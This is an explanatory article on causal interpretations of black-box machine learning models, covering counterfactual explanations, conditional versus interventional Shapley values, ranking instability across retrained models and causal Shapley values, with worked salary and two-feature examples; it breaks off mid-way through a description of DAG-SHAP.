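# Causal explanations of machine learning models from their inputs and outputs, and how well people understand them

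## What it means to say an input caused a model's output

A machine learning model is a computer program that takes in measurements of something, such as a person, a photograph or a text, and returns a prediction. Developers fit the model's rule to many past cases instead of writing it by hand, and the result can be too complicated to understand by reading it. An analyst can still study the model from outside, by working out which parts of its input affect its output. A *black-box model* is any model that an analyst studies this way, either because its inner workings are unknown or because the analyst does not use them.

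Explanations of this kind are causal claims, and they can go wrong in two ways. An input may be correlated with an output without affecting it, or it may affect the output but not the real event that the model predicts.

Older AI systems reasoned by explicit logical steps, and a trace of those steps could form the basis of an explanation, though seldom a satisfying one. Systems that learn from data leave no such trace. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists the strategies the agency was considering: altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, building models with a readable structure from the start, and *model induction*, or experimenting on any given model as a black box to infer an approximate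 explainable one. The approximate model may match the original's outputs on nearly every case and still depend on a different input, if the two inputs usually occur together. Distinguishing between such inputs requires the concepts of cause and effect.

### A salary model

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) describe a psychology experiment about an imaginary AI system that predicts whether a person earns at least £30,000 a year, close to the British median in 2020. The system uses nine *features*, or measured properties of an input, including education level, working in the private or public sector, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse apartment.

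Let X be a person's features and f the rule that the developers fitted. The model's *output* is the predicted salary, Ŷ = f(X), and the *outcome*, Y, is the salary the person really earns. Developers choose f because Ŷ comes close to Y on past cases. As Tešić and Hahn point out, this gives no reason to expect that f follows the process that produces salaries. A feature may be an effect of the outcome, as when people rent penthouses because they have high salaries. Training can also penalise complicated rules (regularisation), which may shrink or remove the contribution of a feature that truly raises pay.

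Some invented numbers make the distinctions concrete. Suppose that f uses only two features, each worth 1 or 0, and predicts a salary in thousands of pounds:

Ŷ = 20 + 8 × (advanced degree) + 6 × (penthouse)

Suppose also that the analyst has records of 100 people. Twenty rent a penthouse, and 15 of those hold an advanced degree. Of the other 80, only 20 hold one.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

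The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not, by itself, support a claim on the next.

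On the lowest rung, the analyst only observes. The average prediction is 32 for the 20 penthouse renters and 22 for the other 80, a gap of 10.

To climb a rung, the analyst takes all 100 records and runs the model twice, first with every penthouse entry set to 1 and then with every entry set to 0. The average outputs are 28.8 and 22.8, a gap of 6. This is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. Pearl writes it as do(X = x). The other 4 in the original gap came from degrees, which three quarters of the renters hold and only a quarter of the others.

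*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the values entered into the algorithm. Changing the address entered for a person, for example, doesn't change where that person lives. An analyst can therefore compute an input's effect on the output without knowing anything about causes in the outside world. The analyst only needs to know that the inputs determine the output.

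The top rung concerns a single case. Tom holds an advanced degree and does not rent a penthouse, so the model predicts 28 and places him below the £30,000 line. If his record had shown a penthouse, the model would have predicted 34. A statement of how an input would have had to differ for the model to give another output is called a *counterfactual explanation*. We can check this one by running the model once more, because f is fixed and Tom's record contains every input. The same question about Tom's real salary is far harder to answer. Pearl's procedure has three steps: infer Tom's unrecorded circumstances from what is known of him, make the change, and work out what follows, including any changes in other features. Counterfactual explanations usually skip this procedure, and *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) argues that, although they seem causal, they are not counterfactuals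 in Pearl's sense.

A *causal graph* records which things affect which, with arrows running from causes to their direct effects. On ordinary assumptions about pay, the graph for this example is:

- advanced degree → salary → penthouse
- advanced degree → Ŷ
- penthouse → Ŷ

The graph has no arrow from penthouse to salary. It also shows where the misleading difference of 4 came from. A degree raises the prediction directly, and it makes a penthouse more likely by raising salary. The degree is therefore a *confounder* of the penthouse and the output, meaning a common cause that makes two variables go together even when neither affects the other. If the penthouse term is deleted from the formula, so that the model ignores housing, penthouse renters' predictions still average 4 more than everyone else's, but intervening on the penthouse entry no longer has any effect.

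Causal links between the features can matter as well. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecasting model and a television presenter who reads out its forecast. The model's forecast and the presenter's are identical every day, so no amount of observation can distinguish them, but only the model can forecast the weather.

### Explanation as what would have made a difference

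The case for treating causes as explanations comes from the philosophy of science. Influential twentieth-century accounts held that to explain a fact is to derive it from laws and background conditions, or to show that it was probable. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) recall a well-known problem with these accounts. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and the shadow does not explain the height, but logical and statistical relations hold equally well in both directions. The accounts also let irrelevant facts count as explanations. For example, a man who takes birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

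The philosopher Woodward (1997) argued in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that a successful explanation traces a pattern of dependence that shows what would happen under certain changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the developed view, in which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. The intervention must affect E only through C, as in a randomised experiment. Explaining why E took the value it did then requires a true generalisation that links C to E, the actual value of C, and a way to work out how E would have differed had C been different. A man's birth control pills fail this test as an explanation of why he did not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

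Woodward also requires that the generalisation be *invariant*, meaning that it stays true under at least some interventions. Hooke's law, for example, holds when someone stretches a spring, unless they stretch it too far. The salary model's formula holds for every record that anyone enters, so it can explain the model's outputs. The statistical link between penthouses and salaries would stop holding if people began to rent penthouses in the hope of a raise, so it does not explain their salaries.

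Critics object that Woodward's account favours detail without limit, because a lower-level description always lets us answer more questions about what would have been different. The objection has some force for black-box models, since a full printout of a neural network would let us answer every such question about its output without helping anyone understand it. Sani and colleagues deal with this by choosing the level of description in advance. They look for causes among properties that a person would recognise in a picture, such as the shape of a bird's wing, rather than among single pixels. That seems sensible to users in medicine and ornithology, but the choice is based on what people can use and does not follow from Woodward's criterion.

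Explaining one decision is also different from explaining how a model behaves in general. Philosophers call the explanation of a particular event a *token* explanation and that of a kind of event a *type* explanation. In the example, a penthouse adds 6 to any prediction, which is a general fact about the model, but whether this changes the decision depends on the person. It raises Tom's prediction from 28 to 34, which is above the threshold, while someone without a degree would go from 20 to 26 and stay below it. Sani and colleagues aim to explain general behaviour, whereas counterfactual explanations concern single decisions.

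Many methods for explaining single decisions produce an *attribution*, a set of numbers that divides the credit for one output among the features. Janzing and colleagues measure credit relative to the model's average output, which is 24 in the example. Tom's prediction of 28 is 4 above that average. His degree contributes +5.2, because he has one and only 35 in 100 people do, and his lack of a penthouse contributes −1.2. The penthouse therefore looks minor, although having one would have been enough to reverse the decision. Both statements are correct, because an attribution compares Tom with the average person, while a counterfactual explanation compares him with an altered version of himself. The credit is easy to calculate here because the formula only adds. When features interact, the credit for each depends on the order in which they are introduced, so Shapley values, a method from game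 theory, average over all the orders.

### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

A *cause of the output* is a feature whose change alters what the model returns. A *cause of the outcome* is a factor whose change alters the real event that the model predicts. The salary model has examples of every combination:

| Factor | Changes the predicted salary | Changes the real salary |
|---|---|---|
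| Advanced degree | Yes | Yes |
| Penthouse | Yes | No |
| Private or public sector | No, the formula omits it | Yes |
| Office plant | No | No |

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* calls the distinction "crucial but easily overlooked", and several lines of research have arrived at it separately. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) imagine a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Taking cough drops changes a visitor's symptoms, and therefore the prediction, but leaves the visitor just as infected. They call reversing the prediction *acceptance* and reversing the real condition *improvement*. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) makes the same distinction between gaming a model and improving. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta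 and colleagues, 2026) describes loan applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores without becoming better able to repay.

König and colleagues note that removing features like the penthouse would make the model less accurate, because features that people can manipulate are often highly predictive. An explanation is also not faulty just because it points to such a feature. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the model responded to, even if that was cough drops or a penthouse, whereas someone who wants to earn more or be a safer visitor needs to know what causes those outcomes. People readily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

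In 2026 some researchers went further and proposed causality as the common basis for explanation methods. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, blames the field's disagreements on its neglect of the causal model that governs the system being explained. He offers a proof that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for complete answers to six standard questions, which range from what generated the data to why a model made a given decision. The proof depends heavily on its definitions, since he counts an answer as accurate and complete only when it matches the true causal model. Karimi presents this standard as an ideal to approximate, and he grants that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases. His six questions cover the world as well as the model. Questions about the output alone still need no causal model of the world, as Janzing and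 colleagues argued. Joshi and colleagues make a related proposal for research on the internal workings of language models, where they find that researchers often describe correlations as if they were the results of interventions.

### What the analyst has to work with

How firmly an analyst can establish what caused an output depends on their access to the model. An analyst who can query the model at will is in the best position, because they can change one input, hold the others fixed and observe the output, as with the 100 salary records. They must still decide which changes are worth making, since a model will return a number even for a combination of features that no real person has.

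Other analysts have only a record of past inputs and outputs. They can observe the gap of 10 but cannot rerun the model to find the 6, so they must rule out confounders by assumption or with statistical methods known as causal discovery. Sani and colleagues show that an analyst can be in this position even with access to the model. Their bird classifier takes pixels as input, so an analyst can change a pixel but cannot directly set a property such as wing shape. Sani and colleagues therefore used images that people had already labelled with such properties.

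In the remaining situation, the analyst knows the true causes because someone built them in. Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images of bars, circles and rectangles, and made a yes-or-no response depend only on vertical bars and circles. Rectangles were more likely to appear alongside circles, so they were correlated with the response without affecting it. A test like this can expose a method that wrongly identifies rectangles as a cause. However, Sani and colleagues set the causes of the response and then trained a neural network to predict it, so the network's outputs could depend on other features. The network was right on 81 per cent of new images, which makes it reasonable to hope, as they do, that its outputs depend on the same shapes, but does not guarantee it.

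## Mathematical results on dividing credit among inputs

Unlike the salary model, most machine learning models do more than add up their features, which makes the credit harder to divide. Suppose a model returns 1 when two features both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If we start with both features at 0 and change one to 1, the output stays at 0. When we then change the other to 1, the output becomes 1, so whichever feature we change last seems to deserve all the credit.

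The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this kind in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together and have to share it. His solution gives each player the average amount they add to the payoff when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join. In the example, each feature comes last in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1/2.

### The Shapley formula

For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

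φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. We can think of S as the features whose values an analyst already knows. The *value function* v(S) is the output that the analyst would then expect from the model. The second bracket is therefore the change in that expectation when the analyst also learns feature i.

The first bracket is a weight, in which |S| is the number of features in S and n! is the number of ways to order n things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the weight as the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if the analyst learns the features in a random order. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when feature i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two features that could come before it when it comes second.

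Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets no credit.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs.

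The proof breaks any value function into a weighted sum of simple ones. Each equals 1 if the analyst knows every feature in a certain group, and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group get no credit under the dummy condition, and those inside it share the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Additivity then determines the credit for the whole sum.

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets of features, which is more than a million sets for a model with 20 features. Software usually samples the sets instead, although a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

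### Filling in the unknown features

Shapley's conditions determine the formula but not the value function. A model cannot run on a record with blanks in it, so an analyst who wants v(S) has to fill in the features outside S many times over and average the outputs. The two main ways of doing this are:

- **Conditional attribution** fills in the unknown features with the values that usually accompany the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
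- **Interventional attribution** sets the known features and draws the others independently of them: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here E means an average, and x_S is the part of the record that the analyst knows. Some researchers call conditional attribution "observational" and interventional attribution "marginal". The two methods give the same results when the features are independent of one another, but real features rarely are.

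A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose X1 and X2 each equal 1 in half of the records and have the same value in 90 per cent of all records. The model is f = X1, so it does not use X2. We want to explain its output for the record (1, 1).

| What the analyst knows | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

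The only difference is in the third row. Among real records with X2 = 1, 90 per cent also have X1 = 1, so the conditional average is 0.9. If the analyst instead sets X2 to 1 and draws X1 independently, the average stays at 0.5. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so the conditional credits are

- X1: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.30
- X2: ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.20

and the interventional credits are

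- X1: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.50
- X2: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between this output and the average, as efficiency requires. Conditional attribution gives X2 two fifths of the credit because X2 is good evidence about X1. If the features agree in a fraction a of records, X2 gets (a − 0.5)/2, which rises from 0 if the features are unrelated (a = 0.5) to 0.25 if they always match (a = 1). When they always match, the conditional credits no longer show which feature the model uses. For the unusual record (1, 0), X2 gets a negative credit of −0.20, and X1 gets 0.70.

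The choice between interventional and conditional credits also matters for features that the model uses. In the salary model, Tom's interventional credits are +5.2 for his degree and −1.2 for his lack of a penthouse. His conditional credits are about +6.3 and −2.3, because people without penthouses are less likely to hold degrees.

### The argument for interventional attribution

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a popular method and software package for computing Shapley values, in 2017. They defined its values with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, their software sampled the unknown features independently of the known ones. They justified this as an approximation for features that are roughly independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because independent sampling already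 computed the right quantity.

Their argument starts from the premise that an attribution should measure the effect of a feature's value on the output. Observing that X2 = 1 also changes which values of X1 are likely, so the conditional average mixes the influence of X2 with that of X1. This is the same confounding that made the penthouse look worth 10 instead of 6. If the analyst instead sets X2 to 1, X1 keeps its usual distribution, so any change in the average output must come from X2. Intervening on some features breaks their links to the rest but leaves the links among the rest intact.

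Calculating the effect of an intervention normally requires a causal graph of the features. Janzing and colleagues do not need one because they change an entry in a record rather than the real-world feature it describes, so the other entries stay the same.

Conditional attribution can give X2 credit without violating the dummy condition because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, Shapley's conditions apply to the value function v and not to the model f. Learning X2 raises v from 0.5 to 0.9, so X2 is not a dummy in v even though the model never uses it. Interventional attribution always gives zero credit to a feature that the model does not use, so it is the right choice for someone who wants to know which inputs a model uses.

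Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, using simulated data and 10,299 records of smartphone sensor readings. They took a feature's correct credit to be its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average, and reported that interventional values came closer to this. However, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a linear model this formula is the interventional Shapley value, so using it as the standard assumes what the tests were meant to support.

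### Unrealistic inputs

The main objection to interventional attribution is that it runs the model on records that may never occur. In the example, X1 and X2 disagree in 10 per cent of real records but in half of the records the analyst makes up by setting X2 to 1. With real data, an analyst could combine a toddler's height with an adult's weight. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the made-up records for two correlated features, and some fall well outside the region the training data covers.

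Nothing in training makes a model's outputs sensible on unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a model that gives the correct output for every realistic input and so makes no errors in testing. Its interventional attributions could still be badly misleading, because they also depend on its outputs for unrealistic inputs. Dishonest developers can exploit this. The paper cites 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, who took models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, and changed their outputs only on unrealistic inputs. The resulting attributions gave the sensitive feature no credit.

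Blöbaum and Minorics had co-written the original argument for interventional attribution, and their reply with Taufiq concedes the objection without giving up interventions. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

where Z is a region of realistic inputs. The analyst sets the known features and draws the others as before, but throws away any record that falls outside Z. In practice this requires a second model to judge which records are realistic.

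The drawback of this repair is that it can again give credit to an unused feature, as the two-feature example shows. If the analyst counts all four possible records as realistic, ManifoldShap gives 0.50 to X1 and 0 to X2, the unused feature, exactly as ordinary interventional attribution does. If the analyst rules out the records in which X1 and X2 disagree, then setting X2 to 1 leaves only records in which X1 is also 1, and each feature gets 0.25.

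When two features always match in realistic inputs, no method that looks only at those inputs can tell the model f = X1 from the model f = X2, because both give the same output on all of them. Telling them apart requires an unrealistic input in which the features differ. Whether such inputs are worth testing depends on who will use the model. If loan applicants can change one entry on a form without changing the others, the model will eventually receive mismatched entries, and it will then matter which feature it uses.

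### When the question is about the data

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue that interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data", so the choice between them should depend on the application. They support this view with two experiments.

In the first, they trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of attribution, then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is expected, because the conditional ranking can place features that the model hardly uses near the top. The experiment is still the relevant test for an applicant who wants to know what would change the model's decision.

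The second experiment used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, then fitted a Lasso model, a kind of linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they could give credit to a gene that affected the response even when the Lasso had picked a correlated gene instead. This is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test in the laboratory. But the advantage depends partly on the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues switched to an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, interventional values also spread credit among those features.

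Credit for unused features may also help to detect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, yet conditional attribution gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. Conditional attribution could likewise give credit to race in a lender's model that excludes race but depends on features closely tied to it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over such cases the "indirect influence" debate, and gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans by neighbourhood and so excluded racial minorities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary analysis of correlations can also find features that stand in for an excluded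 one.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects the division between values that are true to the model and values that are true to the data. It argues that conditional values are true to both, though it still recommends interventional values in court and conditional ones in a hospital. Conditional values do depend on both the model and the data, but each value combines the two effects in a single number. Someone contesting a decision needs to know whether the model uses X2 or only something correlated with it, and they cannot tell from the 0.20 for X2 alone.

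The sources give similar practical advice. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* recommends interventional values for explaining a model and conditional values for exploring relationships in data. Sarpong and Commey suggest using interventional values by default for tabular data and discussing conditional values where the correlations are meaningful.

### Rankings that change when the model changes

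Retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, usually produces a slightly different model. If some features are strongly correlated, the new model may rely on different ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads claim in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint, that this makes a fully satisfactory ranking of features impossible.

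They rank features by overall importance in a model, which could be the average size of a feature's Shapley values across many records. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has more importance than another in a model, the ranking places it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking places one above the other, with no ties.

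The proof needs one assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the *Rashomon property*. For any two features j and k in a correlated group, there must be a model f in which j is more important and another model f′ in which k is more important. A complete ranking has to place one of the features higher, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also places j higher for f′. But k is more important in f′, so a faithful ranking must place k higher. The ranking cannot do both, and the same contradiction arises for f if the ranking places k higher.

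If X1 and X2 are interchangeable in the data, swapping their columns leaves every statistical pattern the same, including their relationship to the outcome. Any model that relies more on X1 can therefore be turned into one that relies more on X2, and is just as accurate on average, by swapping the two inputs before they reach it.

The reasoning is sound, but the result is less surprising than it first appears. A faithful ranking must match the model it explains, and a stable ranking must stay the same across models, so a ranking cannot be both when the features' order of importance differs between models. The swap argument does not depend on correlation, since two unrelated features with identical effects could also trade places from one training run to the next through small random differences. Correlation makes the disagreement larger, because a model that relies almost entirely on one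 of two correlated features can be nearly as accurate as a model that uses both.

The size of this effect varies with the type of model. A Lasso can drop one of two correlated features, whereas a random forest, which averages many independently trained decision trees, treats them almost equally if it has enough trees. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another to correct earlier errors. For this method, Caraker and colleagues derive an importance ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the favoured feature and the other, where ρ is their correlation, which gives 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. When they counted how often real boosted trees used each feature, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

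Interventional attribution does not settle the ranking when correlated features have equal effects on the outcome. Correlation does not distort its credits for a given model, but the models themselves disagree. The interventional credits for the record (1, 1) are 0.50 and 0 if the model is f = X1, and 0 and 0.50 if the model is f = X2. Both sets of credits are correct, but they give opposite rankings. Conditional attribution narrows the gap but still gives opposite rankings, with credits of 0.30 and 0.20 for the first model and 0.20 and 0.30 for the second. Caraker and colleagues prove a general version of this result for conditional attribution when the two features have equal effects and matching positions in the causal graph.

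Caraker and colleagues also tested the claim by simulation, training boosted trees on data in which two correlated features affected the outcome. When the effects were equal, the ranking of the two features reversed between models about half of the time, whether or not they used SHAP's interventional setting. When one effect was three times the other, they report no reversals under either setting. Their results for smaller differences conflict, so it is unclear how different the effects must be before a ranking can be trusted. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, reversals occurred 48 per cent of the time in one experiment and never in another. They also warn that SHAP's interventional setting is an approximation, so the simulations are not a definitive test of the theory.

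The problem could affect people who are refused loans, because lenders in the United States must tell them the main reasons for the refusal. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated. A refusal letter might give low income as the reason after one training run and high debt after the next. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more separately trained models and reporting a tie between features whose averages are too close to rank, which gives up completeness for stability.

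Averaging over 25 models is the wrong choice for the applicant, though, because only one of them refused the loan and the average does not describe it. If a retrained model would have refused the same person for a different reason, then the reason depended on the training run, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. Stability matters more to a researcher who wants to learn about the data from a whole class of models. Caraker and colleagues recognise both aims, but their description of single-model rankings as "unreliable" suits only the researcher's aim. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. This guards against errors of logic but cannot show that their assumptions fit real training.

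### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should state theirs. They stress the value function and the starting point for the comparison. The earlier model, which returns 1 only when both features are 1, shows why the starting point matters. If the comparison starts from (0, 0), each feature gets a credit of 1/2. If it starts from (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit because it is the only one that changes. Both answers are valid, but a reader needs to know the starting point to interpret them.

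They propose a checklist of ten items and illustrate it with a model that predicts loan defaults:

| What to report | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Model and the output to explain | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| What counts as a feature, and how the results are displayed | 14 columns of the dataset |
| Reference point or distribution | 1,000 records from the training data |
| Value function, or how inputs are altered | Interventional |
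| Path or sampling design | Exact method for decision trees |
| Mathematical conditions met and not met | Shapley's four conditions, among others |
| Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
| Sanity checks | Attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised |
| A measure of faithfulness or stability | A low error in predicting the effect of small input changes |
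| Known problems that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Two researchers proposed the checklist, and it is not an agreed standard. Its fourth item alone would prevent much of the confusion between conditional and interventional values, since a reader could tell whether a credit of 0.20 might belong to a feature that the model never uses. The checklist does not cover retraining. Its item on random seeds concerns errors in estimating one model's attributions, and the stability measures that Sarpong and Commey suggest test small changes to the input. A study could therefore report all ten items and still publish a ranking of income and debt that would reverse if the lender retrained the model.

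## Mathematical results on reading a model's explanation as a fact about the world

The attributions in the previous section describe a model. Researchers who train a model on house prices or medical records usually also want to learn about houses or illness. They can use an explanation of the model to learn about causes of the outcome, but only under further assumptions.

### When an average over a model equals a causal effect

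A *partial dependence plot*, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, shows how a model's average output changes as an analyst varies one feature. If X_S is that feature and X_C stands for all the others, the height of the plot at the value x is

PD(x) = E[f(x, X_C)]

The average predictions of 28.8 and 22.8 from the salary example are the two points on the plot for penthouses.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this formula has the same form as Pearl's *back-door formula* for the effect of an intervention on a real outcome Y:

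E[Y | do(X_S = x)] = E over X_C of E[Y | X_S = x, X_C]

The inner average is the typical outcome among cases that have X_S = x and particular values of the other features. The outer average runs over those other values as they occur in the whole population. A model that predicts Y well is a good estimate of the inner average, so its partial dependence plot estimates the right-hand side. The right-hand side equals the causal effect if two conditions hold:

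- None of the other features is an effect of X_S, whether direct or indirect.
- The other features block every *back-door path* from X_S to Y. This is a path along the arrows of the causal graph, in either direction, that starts with an arrow pointing into X_S.

A confounder creates a back-door path because one of its arrows points into X_S and another leads to Y. Holding the confounder fixed blocks the path, but this is impossible if nobody recorded it.

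The salary model fails both conditions. The arrow from salary to penthouse is a back-door path, and no other feature lies on that path to block it. The gap of 6 on the penthouse plot therefore correctly describes the model's predictions, but a penthouse has no effect on real salaries.

The plot for degrees shows a gap of 8, which also misstates the effect of a degree on salary. Suppose the formula gives the right average salary for every kind of person and nothing confounds degrees and pay. The 35 people with degrees then earn 30.6 on average, because 15 of them rent penthouses. The other 65 people earn 20.5 on average, so the effect of a degree is about 10.1. The plot understates this effect because it compares people with the same housing, who tend to have similar salaries. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns that adjusting for a variable that the feature under study affects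 can hide part of the feature's influence or create a false association.

Zhao and Hastie tried the method on data from 506 suburban areas of Boston, using three kinds of model to predict house prices. They assumed that air pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, and that those features block every back-door path. The plots suggested that nitrogen oxides hardly affect prices until their concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, at which point prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or an unrecorded confounder causes the drop.

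In the same raw data, house prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, perhaps because crime is higher in the centre. But when Zhao and Hastie held crime and the other features fixed in a model, predicted prices fell with distance, mainly in areas very close to the centre. The first pattern estimates the total effect of location, including its effect through crime, while the second estimates only the direct effect. A partial dependence plot holds all other features fixed, so it cannot show the total effect of a feature that influences the others.

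The model's accuracy also matters. In data on 398 cars, three models gave different directions for the effect of acceleration on fuel economy. Zhao and Hastie describe their causal assumptions as subjective judgements and advise researchers to treat these plots as a source of hypotheses, not a replacement for an experiment.

### Intervening on the real feature

Janzing and colleagues avoided causal graphs by taking do(X = x) to mean changing an entry in a record. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use the same value function in *Causal Shapley Values*, but take the intervention to mean changing the real feature. If income affects debt, setting a person's income also changes the debts that the analyst fills in. Heskes and colleagues call the resulting credits *causal Shapley values*.

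The earlier example shows the difference. The model is f = X1, the features agree in 90 per cent of records, and we want to explain the output for (1, 1). The only value that depends on the causal graph is v for X2 alone. If X1 causes X2, or if a common cause drives both, then setting X2 to 1 does not change X1, and the average output stays at 0.5. If X2 causes X1, then setting X2 to 1 makes X1 equal 1 in 90 per cent of cases, and the average rises to 0.9.

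Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed another way to use causal knowledge. They fill in unknown features by conditional attribution but change which orders count. Instead of averaging over every order, they usually keep only those in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up Shapley's symmetry condition and keeps the other three. The two methods give these credits for X1 and X2:

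| How the features are related | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 and 0 |
| A common cause drives both | 0.50 and 0 | 0.30 and 0.20 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.40 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, so an analyst with only those cannot choose between the rows. In the middle row, asymmetric values still give X2 some credit, because neither feature causes the other and so both feature orders count. Heskes and colleagues object to this because changing X2 would not change X1 or the output.

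In the last row, the methods give different amounts of credit to a root cause. Heskes and colleagues split each feature's credit into a direct effect, which comes from giving the model the feature's value, and an indirect effect, which comes from changes in other features. All of X2's credit is indirect. Asymmetric values give X2 the whole indirect effect, 0.40, while causal values average over both orders and give it half.

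Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees, the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional attribution attributes both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values give most of the credit to the season, and causal values divide it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the divided credit most natural, but they did not test this with people and call for user studies.

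Asymmetric values also have a technical weakness, because they can change when an analyst adds a causal arrow that represents zero effect. For example, a model might return 1 when exactly one of two unrelated features equals 1. For the record (1, 0), ordinary Shapley values give each feature 1/4. Drawing such an arrow from the first feature to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, while causal values stay at 1/4 each.

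The emphasis on root causes can still be informative. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features.

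Neither method needs a complete causal graph. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers both. Its users supply a partial order of causes, and they may group features whose order they do not know. For causal values, they must also state which groups have a confounder. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong order would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert check the order.

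### Giving credit to arrows

In the causal graph for a model with two features, X1 may have one arrow to X2 and another to the output. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, divide the credit among arrows like these instead of among features. Their method, DAG-SHAP, has four steps:

1. List the possible orders of the arrows, with each arrow into a feature before the arrows out of it.
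2. Go through an order and fix the value that each arrow carries, without changing what the feature's other arrows carry.
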